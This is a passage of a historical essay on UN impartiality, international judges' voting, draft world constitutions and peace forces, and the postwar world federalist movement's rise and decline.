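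But he had a real grievance. The Soviet Union had voted for the operation in July but by September could not stop it, because the Western powers could veto a new resolution to end it. The UN later found a milder remedy. When the Council sent a new force to Egypt in 1973, it set a term of six months, which could be renewed only if no permanent member vetoed it. Most UN missions now work this way, so a great power can end one without interfering in its daily orders.

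Newly independent countries had requested much of the UN's recent help, and few wanted to weaken the organization. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, opposed the troika even though the third secretary would have represented countries like his.

Hammarskjöld died on 18 September 1961, when his aircraft crashed on the way to talks with Katanga's leader. The Soviet government could now block any successor, but doing so would have left the UN with nobody in charge. After six weeks of bargaining, both sides accepted U Thant, Burma's ambassador to the UN. The Assembly appointed him unanimously on 3 November as acting Secretary-General for the rest of Hammarskjöld's term. Thant said he would consult a group of senior advisers, including an American and a Soviet official, but he kept the power to decide. The Soviet government had gained an adviser near the top of the Secretariat and a Secretary-General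 from a neutral country. A year later it accepted Thant for a full term and dropped its troika proposal.

### How international judges vote

Hammarskjöld's comparison with judges can be tested, because judges of the International Court of Justice vote in public. The Assembly and the Council elect the Court's fifteen members for nine years. A state that has no national on the bench may appoint a temporary judge for its own case.

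*Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) examined how judges voted in cases from 1946 to 2004, comparing judges from the countries in dispute with their colleagues. Judges voted for their own state about 90 per cent of the time. When their own state was not involved, they tended to favour states about as rich as their own and, less clearly, those with a similar political system. There was little or no sign that they voted along the lines of military alliances, which fits poorly with the theory that judges vote by bloc.

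Judges' preference for their home states persisted in cases from 2005 to 2016. Newer work on blocs gives more support to Khrushchev's claim. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, used the judges' votes up to January 2023 to estimate where each stood relative to the others, and compared the results with their home states' positions in the General Assembly. The judges divided along much the same lines as the states. Dyevre had to leave out unanimous votes because they show no differences between judges, so the finding describes how judges split when they disagree, not how often politics decides a case.

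These studies do not show that the judges voted dishonestly. Governments choose people whose legal views they like, and a lawyer trained in one country may sincerely find that country's arguments more convincing. The effect on a losing state is the same as if the judges had voted dishonestly.

The Court still reaches decisions because it votes by majority. If each party appoints a temporary judge and each judge supports the party that appointed them, those two votes cancel out and the fifteen regular members decide. In 1986 the Court ruled by 12 votes to 3 that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The American judge dissented, consistent with the 90 per cent figure, but the French, Italian and Norwegian judges, all from NATO countries, voted against the United States. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a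 Security Council resolution calling for compliance with it.

### Officials and inspectors

A single official has no colleagues to outvote him, and the European Commission gives some idea of what can follow. Its members are banned from taking instructions from governments and swear an oath to that effect, the same independence that Herriot ridiculed in the planned defence commissioners. This evidently did not remove bias toward their home countries. Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider reported in 2018 that a country's share of the European Union budget rose by about one percentage point, or some €850 million a year, while one of its nationals was commissioner for agriculture.

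That commissioner had a lot of money to distribute and wide discretion over it. Inspectors usually answer narrower questions, and they have contradicted powerful governments. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic and that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States, the agency's largest contributor, was arguing the opposite. It invaded Iraq within two weeks, and its own investigators later found no such programme. The UN's joint team on chemical weapons in Syria blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack in 2017, although Russia was protecting that government in the Council.

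The test-ban administrator's job would have been closer to ElBaradei's than to Hammarskjöld's in the Congo. He would have worked from instrument readings and written criteria, which would have left less room for his sympathies. Khrushchev applied a lesson from the Congo operation, which had a one-paragraph mandate, to a control system that negotiators had spent more than two years defining.

Later events gave more support to his remark about espionage. In 1999 American newspapers reported that United States intelligence had used the UN's special commission in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Many of the commission's inspectors were on loan from their governments, which still paid them. Hammarskjöld had warned at Oxford against filling more than about a third of the Secretariat with people on short-term loan, because their careers depended on governments at home. When the Council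 replaced the commission in December 1999, it made the new inspectors UN employees.

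## Votes, courts and police in draft world constitutions

Khrushchev wanted to guard against biased officials by letting each bloc stop the administration from acting. Draft world constitutions instead divided power among a legislature, an executive and courts, as national constitutions do. A world police force would then answer to laws and judges.

Three drafts show the range of designs. A committee at the University of Chicago published a constitution for a world republic in 1948. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn's *World Peace through World Law*, first published in 1958, rewrote the UN Charter article by article. Activists adopted the Constitution for the Federation of Earth at Innsbruck, Austria, in 1977 and amended it in 1991. No government has put any of them into force.

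| | Chicago draft | Clark and Sohn | Federation of Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Council of 99 | General Assembly, with up to 30 seats for a nation | Three houses, for peoples, nations and expert "counselors" |
| Executive | President, for a single six-year term | Council of 17, which the Assembly can remove | Presidium of five, elected by the parliament |
| Courts | Grand Tribunal of 60 and a Supreme Court of seven | International Court of Justice, regional courts for individuals, and an Equity Tribunal | World Supreme Court with specialised benches |
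| Armed force | Seven voting Guardians control it | Peace Force of 200,000 to 600,000 | Lightly armed police, no army |
| Limits on power | Tribune of the People; large majorities for emergency powers | Short list of powers, bill of rights, ceiling on revenue | Bill of rights, ombudsman, no executive power to suspend the constitution |

### The Chicago committee's Guardians

Robert Hutchins, chancellor of the University of Chicago, and ten colleagues, including Borgese, worked on the Chicago draft from November 1945 to July 1947. Their *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (1948) declared that "the age of nations must end". Voters everywhere would elect one delegate for each million people to a Federal Convention, which would meet for 30 days every three years. The Convention would choose the president and the Council, which would make the laws.

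Nine councillors would come from each of nine world regions, and another 18 could come from anywhere. The United States and Russia would each lead a region. Each region's delegates would nominate 27 candidates, and the whole Convention would elect nine of them. Americans made up about 6 per cent of the world's population, so foreign delegates would have a large say in which Americans sat on the Council.

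Only the world government could make or hold arms above the level that a Chamber of Guardians would set for national militias. The president would chair the Chamber, and the Council and the Grand Tribunal would together elect its six other members. (Ayusawa, in *World Peace Through World Law*, a Japanese essay that borrows Clark and Sohn's title, says the president appoints the Guardians, but the draft has them elected.) Serving officers could not be Guardians. A Guardian from a region in revolt would have to leave unless the others unanimously decided otherwise.

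The Council could question the Guardians but not overrule them on strategy, and the Guardians could keep their decisions secret. In an emergency, the Guardians could spend money before asking the Council for approval, but those responsible could face impeachment if it refused.

Only the Guardians could propose a state of emergency, which allowed the government to suspend free speech and other liberties. Two-thirds of the Council and two-thirds of the Grand Tribunal had to agree, and the emergency lapsed after six months unless the same majorities renewed it. In a Council of 99, 34 members could prevent a renewal. Ending an emergency early against the Guardians' wishes required 75 councillors and three-quarters of the judges.

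The weakest part of the design was the president's power over the courts. He was also chief justice and appointed the other judges, though two-thirds of the Council could object. The first president would appoint all sixty judges. Twelve would then retire every three years, so each later president would normally appoint 24 during his term. Impeachment needed the votes of three-quarters of the Grand Tribunal, so 16 loyal judges could block it.

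The Tribune of the People was meant to protect individuals and minorities from this government. The office would go to the runner-up in the election for Tribune, so that the losing side was represented, and the Tribune would come from a different region than the president. He could take cases to court but would command nobody. The committee discussed its work in a journal until 1951 but, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, never wrote a second draft.

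### Clark and Sohn's Assembly and courts

Clark had advised the American secretary of war, and Sohn taught law at Harvard. They wanted a world authority that dealt only with peace and disarmament, and thought governments would find amendments to the Charter easier to accept than a new constitution. Ayusawa records that they sent out 3,000 copies of an early version and revised it after receiving hundreds of replies.

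The General Assembly would become a legislature with binding powers over disarmament and the use of force. The Security Council and its veto would disappear. An Executive Council of 17 members would carry out the Assembly's laws, and the Assembly could dismiss it. The four most populous nations would always have seats on the council, but no nation could block a decision alone.

Clark and Sohn also needed a peaceful way to settle the disputes that had led nations to war. The International Court of Justice would decide legal disputes, even without both sides' consent. Political disputes could go to a World Equity Tribunal of 15 people, whom the Assembly would elect for life. Baratta explains in *The Clark-Sohn Plan* that the Tribunal's recommendation would become binding if four-fifths of the Assembly approved it. Any 114 members of the proposed 568-member Assembly could block approval. The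 four largest nations, with 120 seats between them, could do so together, but none could do so alone.

World law would apply to individuals as well as states. If a minister ordered a secret bomb factory, United Nations police could arrest the minister or ask national police to do it, and a regional UN court would hold the trial. Under the updated version of the plan in *The General Assembly* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020), a head of state has no immunity, and an official who could reasonably have refused an order cannot use it as an excuse.

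Trying individuals avoids punishing a whole population for its leaders' crime. But if a government protects an accused minister, the police still have to get past its guards. Acheson had objected to the Baruch Plan that no sheriff could arrest a state, and trying individuals only helps if the state gives them up or the world authority has an army.

### The United Nations Peace Force

Clark and Sohn proposed a standing force of 200,000 to 600,000 professionals and a reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million people, all of them volunteers. Reservists would have some training but no units of their own, and would join the standing force when the Assembly called them.

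No nation could supply more than 3 per cent of the force, a limit that would have moved military strength away from the great powers. The twelve most populous of the plan's 99 nations had about 71 per cent of the total population but could supply at most 36 per cent of the soldiers. At the force's full strength of 600,000, at least 384,000 soldiers would have come from the other 87 countries. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), a study for the American disarmament agency, complained that the plan made militarily important regions insignificant and unimportant ones significant, without evidence that this could work.

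The same twelve countries could not host bases or provide the top commanders. Clark and Sohn preferred islands and peninsulas that were easy to defend, and Sohn later suggested Iceland, Malta, Cyprus, Zanzibar and Ceylon, among others. Their plan went further than Davies's choice of Palestine in the 1930s. It would have kept the force out of reach of the largest armies, but also far from the countries it might most need to restrain.

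*Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) adapts many of the detailed rules. It divides the world into 11 to 20 regions and places between 5 and 10 per cent of the troops in each. The same limits apply to weapons stocks and factories, so a government that seized everything in its region would get no more than a tenth of the total. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had proposed spreading atomic plants among countries for the same reason. Under the 2020 plan, however, the victims of a seizure would no longer have armies, so the rest of the force would have to respond.

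The Peace Force would take its first weapons from disbanding national armies and later make its own. Clark and Sohn would not normally let it have nuclear weapons. A separate UN Nuclear Energy Authority would keep some in reserve, and the Assembly could release them only if someone had used a nuclear weapon or was about to. This was meant to deter a government that had hidden a few bombs, but it would also have made the United Nations the only lawful nuclear power. Lopez-Claros and colleagues reject that solution and bar their force from having any weapon of mass destruction, which leaves it only conventional weapons to use against a government that has cheated on disarmament.

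Clark and Sohn also wanted to protect the UN from members that refused to pay. Each nation would assign part of its taxes to the organisation, up to a combined total of 2 per cent of world output. In 1960, when the UN's regular budget was below $100 million, that limit would have been more than $25 billion. Much of the money would have gone to economic development. But the UN would have no tax collectors, so national officials would collect the money, and a hostile government could tell them to withhold it.

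### Who loses under each voting rule

The Assembly could not easily become a legislature while every state had one vote. Clark and Sohn, quoted in *A World Parliamentary Assembly*, called for "some radical, yet equitable, change" in representation before it became one. Their plan gave larger nations more seats, but fewer per inhabitant. China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States would have 30 seats each, the next eight nations 15 each, and the remaining 87 a total of 311.

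That makes 551 seats. Another 17, probably for colonies and trust territories, bring the total to 568. Without those 17, the four largest nations hold 120 of 551 seats, or 21.8 per cent, and the next eight also hold 120. The table compares these shares with one vote per nation and with votes in proportion to population, using Lopez-Claros and colleagues' figures for the twelve largest nations and the rest.

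| Nations | Equal votes | Clark and Sohn's weights | Votes by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest | 4.0% | 21.8% | About half |
| Next eight | 8.1% | 21.8% | About a fifth |
| Other 87 | 87.9% | 56.4% | 29.0% |

If every nation had one vote, the 87 smaller nations could pass any decision. Under Clark and Sohn's weighted votes, they could still win a simple majority, although they had less than a third of the world's people. The twelve largest nations could together block any decision that needed two-thirds. If votes were proportional to population, those twelve could pass a decision that needed two-thirds without any other nation's vote.

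The effect on each great power has changed since the 1960s. Lopez-Claros and colleagues apply the same approach to the UN's 193 members, using 2017 populations.

| Country | Equal votes | Updated Clark and Sohn weights | Votes by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.5% | 5.3% | 18.5% |
| India | 0.5% | 5.3% | 17.9% |
| United States | 0.5% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Russia | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| France | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
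| United Kingdom | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

China loses most under equal votes, since it has nearly a fifth of the world's population and would get one vote in 193. Clark and Sohn's weights would still give it less than a third of the share it would get by population. Russia has lost the most since the original plan, which ranked the Soviet Union with the United States in the Assembly. Russia would now be in the same group as Mexico and Turkey. The United States is the only country in the table whose share would fall if population replaced Clark and Sohn's weights.

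None of these three rules depends on a country's wealth. The United States could therefore object to all of them, since it has about a fifth of the world economy by Lopez-Claros and colleagues' measure. Schwartzberg's *Revitalizing the United Nations* (2004) proposed weighted votes in both the Assembly and the Security Council. Each country's weight is the average of its share of world population, its share of contributions to the UN budget and an equal share given to every member. Lopez-Claros and colleagues replace the budget share with the country's share of the world economy, which gives China 12.0 per cent of the vote, the United States 8.3 and Russia 1.7.

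Governments already accept weighted votes at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, where the rich countries provide most of the money, but those institutions cannot send soldiers into a member's territory. Weighted voting at the UN would require a Charter amendment, which needs the approval of two-thirds of all members and every permanent member of the Security Council. Countries with fewer than 20 million people make up well over half of the UN, so an amendment could not pass without some of them, and they would lose voting share under the updated Clark and Sohn weights. The permanent members would give up their veto for at most about an eighth of the votes.

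### Police without an army in the Constitution for the Federation of Earth

The Constitution for the Federation of Earth combines several ways of weighting votes to try to avoid disputes over which one to use. Voters would elect the House of Peoples from about 1,000 districts of similar population, which would give China many seats. Small countries would benefit from the House of Nations, where each country would have one, two or three delegates according to its size. Universities would help nominate the 200 counselors in the third house, ten from each of twenty regions.

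The executive would be led by a presidium of five members, one from each of five continental divisions, who would take turns as president. They could not veto laws, and the parliament could remove them, as well as the attorneys general who supervised the police. An ombudsman's office would defend people's rights against the world government.

The drafters' main safeguard against military rule was to give the world government no army. Its police could carry only the weapons they needed to arrest individuals. Such a force could hardly stage a coup against a large country, but it also could not arrest a president whose soldiers refused to disarm. The design therefore depends on states willingly giving up their armies and not rebuilding them, because the police would be too weak to force them.

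### Niebuhr's objection

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American theologian, attacked the whole approach in "The Illusion of World Government" (1949). He argued that people cannot create a government just by writing a constitution, and that a government can do little to create the community it depends on. He thought police can restrain a few lawbreakers because most citizens already obey the law, but cannot hold together a society whose main groups do not trust one another.

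Niebuhr accepted that trade, a sense of duty to humanity and the fear of atomic war gave the world some unity, but he did not think it was enough. He wrote that peoples had often united because they feared a common enemy, but not because they feared one another. The American states, for example, had fought a war together before they adopted their constitution in 1787.

Hutchins argued that institutions and communities help each other to grow, and that living under the American constitution had taught people to think as Americans. The Coal and Steel Community gives this some support, since France and West Germany accepted a common court only a few years after the war. But the French parliament then rejected a merged army with the same partners. This suggests that institutions can require a little more trust than countries already have, but not much more when soldiers are involved.

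Clark and Sohn could instead answer that an authority limited to preventing war needs less agreement than a full government. People who disagree about religion or property may still want to avoid a nuclear war. This argument is stronger for banning bombs than for settling the disputes behind wars. Baratta mentions the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as a case that Clark and Sohn considered for the Equity Tribunal. The losing side would have to accept judgments about land and security from 15 strangers and a foreign majority, which would require much of the trust that Niebuhr thought was missing.

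Niebuhr's argument is most damaging to the Chicago draft, which would have regulated trade, migration and credit as well as arms. It is harder to apply to narrower plans because he did not say how much community was enough.

### World tyranny and world civil war

Kant warned in 1795 that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. The philosopher John Rawls agreed in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), predicting that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire troubled by civil wars. Opponents of a bad world government would also have no foreign country to flee to and no foreign army to help them.

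Clark and Sohn tried to prevent a coup by the force by mixing nationalities, dispersing its bases and placing it under a committee rather than one general. Sohn later proposed five or seven commanders, preferably all from small countries, to prevent the rise of a new Caesar. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* objected that he offered no evidence that a committee could command an army, or that small countries could supply commanders with enough talent and experience. The study also raised doubts about the French Foreign Legion as a model for a mixed force. In April 1961, one of the Legion's parachute regiments had joined a revolt by French generals in Algiers.

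The risk of civil war, by contrast, favours a stronger world force and weaker national ones. Clark and Sohn let nations keep lightly armed police, up to two for every thousand inhabitants and never more than 500,000. The Soviet Union, with over 210 million people, could have kept more than 420,000, over twice the minimum strength of the Peace Force, though its police would have had no tanks or aircraft. These police would give a country some protection against a tyrannical world government, but they could also become the core of a rebel army. A much stronger Peace Force would make rebellion hopeless, but it would also make a coup more dangerous.

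The United States, which supporters often cited as proof that a federation could keep peace among its members, failed to do so in 1861. Eleven states formed their own government and raised armies within months, and several hundred thousand people died in the war that followed. A world constitution could have failed in the same way if a large region believed that the majority threatened its way of life.

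Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, draws a more useful lesson from the early United States. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he argues that people need protection from both anarchy and an overly powerful ruler, and that nuclear weapons have made anarchy among states too dangerous. Before 1861 the American states shared a government but kept their own militias, so neither the states nor the central government held all the force. Deudney wants states to bind one another in a similar way, with nuclear weapons controlled so that nobody can use them quickly or alone. This addresses the fear of tyranny better than giving one force all the heavy weapons, but it is less helpful against a state that breaks the rules, because the others must again agree to act.

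Alexander Wendt, another political scientist, argues in "Why a World State Is Inevitable" (2003) that a world state will probably emerge within 100 to 200 years. States and peoples want others to recognise them as equals, and wars become more destructive as technology improves. Wendt expects these pressures to lead states first to collective security and eventually to a shared authority over the use of force, which might not need a single world army. He responds to concerns about tyranny by arguing that people already live under threat from foreign states that do not answer to them, and that a world state could at least be made accountable.

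Wendt is right that the present system has no protection against some kinds of abuse. But his comparison assumes a reasonably accountable world state, which the drafters had found hard to guarantee even on paper. The desire for recognition also does not always favour a common authority, because great powers have often sought recognition through privileges, such as the veto, that a world state would have to take away.

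## Public support for world federalism and its collapse

A draft world constitution could take effect only if governments consented. From 1945 a popular movement, strongest in the United States, tried to win that consent by persuading voters and legislators. Its members called themselves world federalists because they wanted nations to share power with a world government as the American states share it with Washington. In 1949 about a hundred members of Congress sponsored a resolution supporting the idea, but by the early 1950s the idea had almost disappeared from American politics.

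### Reves and the atomic scientists

Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born publisher, gave the movement its main argument in *The Anatomy of Peace*, published shortly before the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. He held that groups go to war when no common law stands above them, whatever their religion or economic system. Barons fought one another until kings subdued them, and cities fought until larger states absorbed them. He concluded that treaties between sovereign states could only postpone war, and that lasting peace needed a law above the states, which courts could apply to individuals. Einstein recommended the book, and Reader's Digest serialised it.

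Reves's history was a poor guide to winning consent, because kings had mostly subdued barons by force. The physicist Leo Szilard saw this difficulty and thought the real question was whether a world government could come about "without going through a third world war". He contributed to *One World or None*, a 1946 collection of essays by scientists and others. In *JFK, One World or None*, Wofford and Daley (2014) count the collection among the movement's most influential books.

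Einstein wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to start a world government together and give it power over all military matters. Time's *Einstein on Politics* quotes his suggestion that the Soviets write the first draft of its constitution, since only the Americans and British had the bomb. In 1946 he and Szilard founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists to warn the public about nuclear weapons.

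### United World Federalists and its allies abroad

Five American groups merged at Asheville, North Carolina, on 23 February 1947 to form United World Federalists (UWF), according to SNAC's *United World Federalists (U.S.)*. The founders endorsed the UN but wanted a world government with "authority to enact, interpret and enforce world law", as quoted in PeaceVoice's *The U.S. Campaign for Democratic World Federation* (2022). Cord Meyer, a former marine, was its first president.

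UWF membership peaked at 47,000 in 1949, or about one American in 3,000, according to Baratta's *The Politics of World Federation* (2004). Harris Wofford, who had founded a student branch of the movement in 1942 and later became a senator, recalls 720 chapters. The only large gift to the cause, $1 million from the farm machinery heiress Anita McCormick Blaine, went to a separate foundation, which failed.

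Federalists from several countries met in Montreux, Switzerland, in August 1947 to form a world movement. By 1950 it had 73 member organisations in 22 countries and 151,000 individual members. Some governments seemed receptive. The new constitutions of France and Italy allowed limits on sovereignty for the sake of peace, provided that other countries accepted them too.

Henry Usborne, a British Labour member of parliament, proposed that people hold unofficial elections, without waiting for governments, for a convention that would write a world constitution. Fyke Farmer, an American lawyer, worked out the details in *Plan for Representation in World Constituent Assembly at Geneva, 1950*, with one delegate for each million people. He hoped American state legislatures would let voters use the regular election machinery, while European supporters organised their own ballots. Tennessee passed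 a law to elect delegates, but the assembly that met in Geneva at the end of 1950 had hardly any elected members.

### Peace alone, or peace with justice

Federalists disagreed about which countries to include. Clarence Streit, an American journalist, had proposed a union of democracies in 1939, while others wanted a federation open to every country. The Harvard Crimson (1955) blamed this quarrel for the near-collapse of Streit's organisation, Federal Union, in 1945. But Draper's *World Government* (1949) still ranked it among the most important of about eight American groups.

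World federalists also disagreed about what a world government should do. UWF wanted one with only the powers needed to prevent war, because governments would accept it more readily. The Chicago committee's draft constitution called justice "the prerequisite of peace" and gave its world government wide economic powers. On this view, a world police force that could stop wars but do nothing about poverty or colonial rule would protect an unfair distribution of land and wealth, and poor countries would have little reason to support it.

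American opinion favoured the narrower plan. The National Opinion Research Center's *The Climate of Opinion in the United States and Other Countries*, a summary of surveys up to the spring of 1947, found people often more willing to give up national control in politics than in economics. They hesitated to let the UN regulate trade or immigration. But the Chicago committee was right about the rest of the world, where many people had more to gain from economic change than from a guarantee of existing borders. A federation open to all nations would have needed their consent as well as that of Americans.

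### What the polls measured

The movement's supporters often cited polls showing majority support for world government. The table gives the main American results from the National Opinion Research Center and from *The Quarter's Polls* (1945), a regular roundup of published polls.

| Date and pollster | What the question proposed | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945, National Opinion Research Center | If the world organisation tries to stop the use of atomic bombs, it should become "a kind of world government" that bans them everywhere | 54% |
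| October 1945, Gallup | The UN Security Council should control the secret of making the bomb | 17% |
| Spring 1946, National Opinion Research Center | The UN should ban atomic weapons, even if the United States has to destroy its own | 56% |
| Spring 1946, National Opinion Research Center | UN inspectors should check every country, even if others then learn how America makes its bombs | 39% |
| August 1946, Gallup | The UN should become "a world government with power to control the armed forces of all nations", including the United States | 54% |
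| August 1946, Roper | The United States should give up its army and navy and send men to an international police force, if every other country does the same | 52% |
| March 1947, *Fortune* | America should "start plans for a world government" | 17% |

The September 1945 poll is weaker evidence of support for world government than it appears. It asked whether a world government or a world police force with its own atomic bombs had the better chance of working, so someone who wanted neither could still choose world government. A month later, 71 per cent of Americans wanted their country to keep the secret of the bomb to itself, although 65 per cent expected other nations to develop bombs anyway.

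Gallup's August 1946 question is better evidence because it mentioned control of American forces. Only 24 per cent said no. But Gallup did not specify who would run the world government or how many votes the United States would have. *Fortune* also offered the options of continuing to rely on the UN as it was or forming separate alliances, and support for a world government fell to 17 per cent. Opinion may have changed a little in the seven months between the two polls, but the different questions more likely explain the gap. Many Americans liked the idea of a stronger UN, but far fewer wanted to start building a replacement.

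Support also fell when a question mentioned a sacrifice. Americans were more willing to give up their bombs than the secret of making them, perhaps because a country that kept the secret could build more. When pollsters asked in November 1945 what the government should do first, 57 per cent chose passing a law for compulsory military training, and 36 per cent chose trying to abolish such training in every country. In Canada, 58 per cent opposed and 32 per cent favoured inviting Moscow to join a world government and giving it the secrets of the bomb.

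Americans with more education were much more likely to support international enforcement. Given a choice between a bigger American army and a world police force, 79 per cent of those who had attended college chose the police force, compared with 41 per cent of those who had left school by the eighth grade. Federalists campaigned heavily on campuses and may have overestimated their support elsewhere. In September 1946, 47 per cent of Americans said that no world organisation would ever be strong enough to prevent wars.

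### Resolutions in the states and in Congress

In 1941, North Carolina's legislature became the first to ask Congress to work for a world federation. In April 1949 it applied for a convention to amend the United States Constitution so that the country could negotiate or ratify a constitution for a world government with "limited powers adequate to assure peace" (Congressional Record, 1949). Five other states made similar applications that year. Congress must call a convention when two-thirds of the states apply, which then meant 32 of 48.

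Most of the other state resolutions only expressed support. PeaceVoice counts 23 legislatures that passed one, while Wofford and Daley say more than half the states did so between 1941 and 1951. The difference may come from what each account includes, since some resolutions asked for much less than others.

House Concurrent Resolution 64, introduced in June 1949, said that American foreign policy should aim to strengthen the UN and "seek its development into a world federation". Any country could join, and the federation would have only the powers its members had agreed to give it. Baratta and *A History of Global Governance* both give 111 House sponsors, while Wofford and Daley count 91 in the House and 21 in the Senate. The larger House figure may include members who signed later, or it may originally have been a rough total for both chambers. On either count, at least a fifth of the House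 sponsored the resolution, including two future presidents, John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford.

Members of Congress risked little by supporting the world federation resolution. A concurrent resolution does not go to the president and has no legal force. This one, which neither chamber passed, stated the "sense of the Congress" and set no date for a conference. It did not specify how countries would vote in the federation or what would happen to the American army. A representative could support it in June 1949 and vote for military aid to Western Europe a few months later without contradiction.

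A Senate subcommittee heard eight competing proposals in February 1950. John Hickerson, an assistant secretary of state, asked whether Americans would accept being "a minority in the parliament of such a union", and also asked about a common currency and standard of living. The questions about currency and living standards were unfair to UWF, which wanted a government limited to preventing war, but the question about being a minority applied to any plan in which other countries could outvote the United States. According to Time, the senators grew steadily more sceptical and were ready to settle for a new pledge of support for the UN.

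### Soviet hostility

The Soviet government had rejected world government well before Congress considered it. In September 1947 Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's closest associates, told the founding meeting of the Cominform, an organisation of European communist parties, that the campaign for world government served to hide "the unbridled expansion of American imperialism". In the passage quoted by Geib, he described its supporters as "bourgeois intellectual cranks and pacifists" and presented the Soviet Union as the defender of national independence.

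Einstein had meanwhile written an open letter to the UN General Assembly. He wanted voters to elect the Assembly's delegates directly, and suggested that if the Soviet Union refused to join a world government, other countries should form one and keep membership open to it. Four Soviet scientists, including Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, attacked the letter in the Moscow magazine *New Times*. The Emergency Committee reprinted their article with Einstein's answer as *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions and A Reply to the Soviet Scientists* (1948).

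The Soviet scientists argued that a world government would be a cover for the rule of capitalist monopolies, and that money would decide the elections Einstein proposed. They said their country had fought for its independence and would not hand it to a foreign majority. They thought a government formed without the Soviet Union would be a bloc directed against it.

Einstein agreed with much of their criticism of capitalism but did not think capitalism explained war. He replied that socialist states that kept full sovereignty could also go to war, and that a world government limited to security need not interfere with anyone's economy. He also tried to answer the charge that he wanted to force the Soviet Union to join. In letters of 1948 quoted in History News Network's *Albert Einstein's letters on how to deal with the USSR*, he wrote that the Russians should find membership preferable "out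 of pure self-interest".

He was right that a socialist economy does not rule out war, as the fighting between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 later showed. But he did not have a good answer to the fear of a foreign majority. A world government with power over all armies could threaten Soviet socialism even if its constitution never mentioned economics, and in 1948 most of the countries likely to join first were friendly to the United States. Hickerson soon raised the same fear on behalf of Americans.

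### Why support fell after 1949

Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test on 23 September 1949. *To seek development of the United Nations into a world federation* (1950) records the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' hearings on the resolution less than three weeks later, on 12 and 13 October. Federalists could argue that the test proved them right, since scientists had warned that the American monopoly would not last. Most Americans had expected other countries to get the bomb, so the test alone does not explain why support fell. It probably mattered mainly because it made the Soviet Union more frightening as a partner.

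NATO did more damage because it gave Americans another answer to that fear. The treaty, signed in April 1949, promised protection from the Soviet Union without a parliament that could outvote the United States. Hickerson told the senators that the country was already building closer relations with other nations through NATO and the UN, and that a federation might weaken it. Even some federalists turned to the idea of an Atlantic union. Will Clayton, a former under-secretary of state, asked the subcommittee to support a union of seven NATO members, which would have excluded the countries that a world federation most needed to restrain.

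The Senate held its hearings four months before the Korean War began, in the same month that Senator Joseph McCarthy started his public campaign against alleged communists in government. The resolution was already in trouble before the war or McCarthy's campaign could have had much effect. The war then made a universal federation look even less plausible, because American soldiers under the UN flag were fighting communist armies.

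Anti-communists accused the federalists of disloyalty, even though Moscow was accusing them of serving American imperialism. State legislatures began to withdraw their resolutions, and in 1952 Congress barred the State Department from spending money to promote "one world government". According to a history on culture-of-peace.info, anti-communism virtually destroyed the American peace movement in the 1950s. Such attacks could frighten away members and politicians, but the withdrawals also show how weak the original commitment had been. Legislators who had risked nothing by passing a resolution had little reason to defend it once it became a liability. Meyer left UWF's leadership and joined the Central Intelligence Agency.

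These pressures explain why the American movement shrank. Soviet opposition was a more fundamental obstacle, since a federation without the Soviet Union could not have prevented the war that federalists feared most. Even a much larger UWF would have had no way to persuade Stalin, whose citizens could not campaign for world federation.

Baratta and the historian Lawrence Wittner both blame the Cold War for the movement's collapse but differ on its influence. Baratta treats federalism as a political campaign that reached its climax in the congressional hearings. He argues that world federalism would remain "an idle dream" until it became a matter for domestic politics. Wittner (2024), in *The Forgotten Element in Averting Nuclear Catastrophe*, places the movement within a wider protest against nuclear weapons, which he says made governments more hesitant about the bomb. He thinks the Baruch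 Plan "owed much" to this protest.

The atomic scientists' warnings probably helped put international control on the government's agenda. But United World Federalists (UWF) played no part in the Baruch Plan, because it was founded seven weeks after Baruch resigned. Baratta thinks the American government came closest to supporting a world federation in 1942–43 and 1946, before the movement was at its strongest. By the time federalists had members in every state, officials had turned to alliances.

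### The movement's later work

After 1965 the federalists largely gave up on rewriting the UN Charter and worked to reform existing institutions, according to SourceWatch's *World Federalist Movement*. Elisabeth Mann Borgese, who had worked with the Chicago committee, organised conferences that contributed to the law of the sea. In the 1990s the World Federalist Movement led an alliance of private organisations that campaigned for the International Criminal Court. Governments adopted the court's treaty in 1998.

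The International Criminal Court applies one of the federalists' central ideas by trying individuals for crimes such as genocide, and it can charge a head of state. It has no police, so it depends on governments to arrest suspects. The United States, Russia and China have not joined.

The World Federalist Movement and UWF's successor, Citizens for Global Solutions, now ask for smaller changes than their founders did. By 2025 they supported wider use of the International Court of Justice to settle disputes and a UN parliamentary assembly that would at first only advise governments. Federalists have also returned to an idea from a 1948 House resolution, a conference to review the UN Charter under Article 109. Two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call one. No permanent member can veto that decision, but each could block any resulting amendment.

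## General disarmament under a peace force, 1961–1962

A decade after world federalism faded from American politics, the American and Soviet governments both proposed to abolish national armies. Nikita Khrushchev had asked the General Assembly in September 1959 for general and complete disarmament within four years. States would keep only the armed forces they needed for internal order. Bloomfield (1963), in his *Foreword* to a collection of papers on international force, recounts that Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, added a condition early in 1960 that a world authority gain military strength as national armies shrank.

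### The McCloy–Zorin principles

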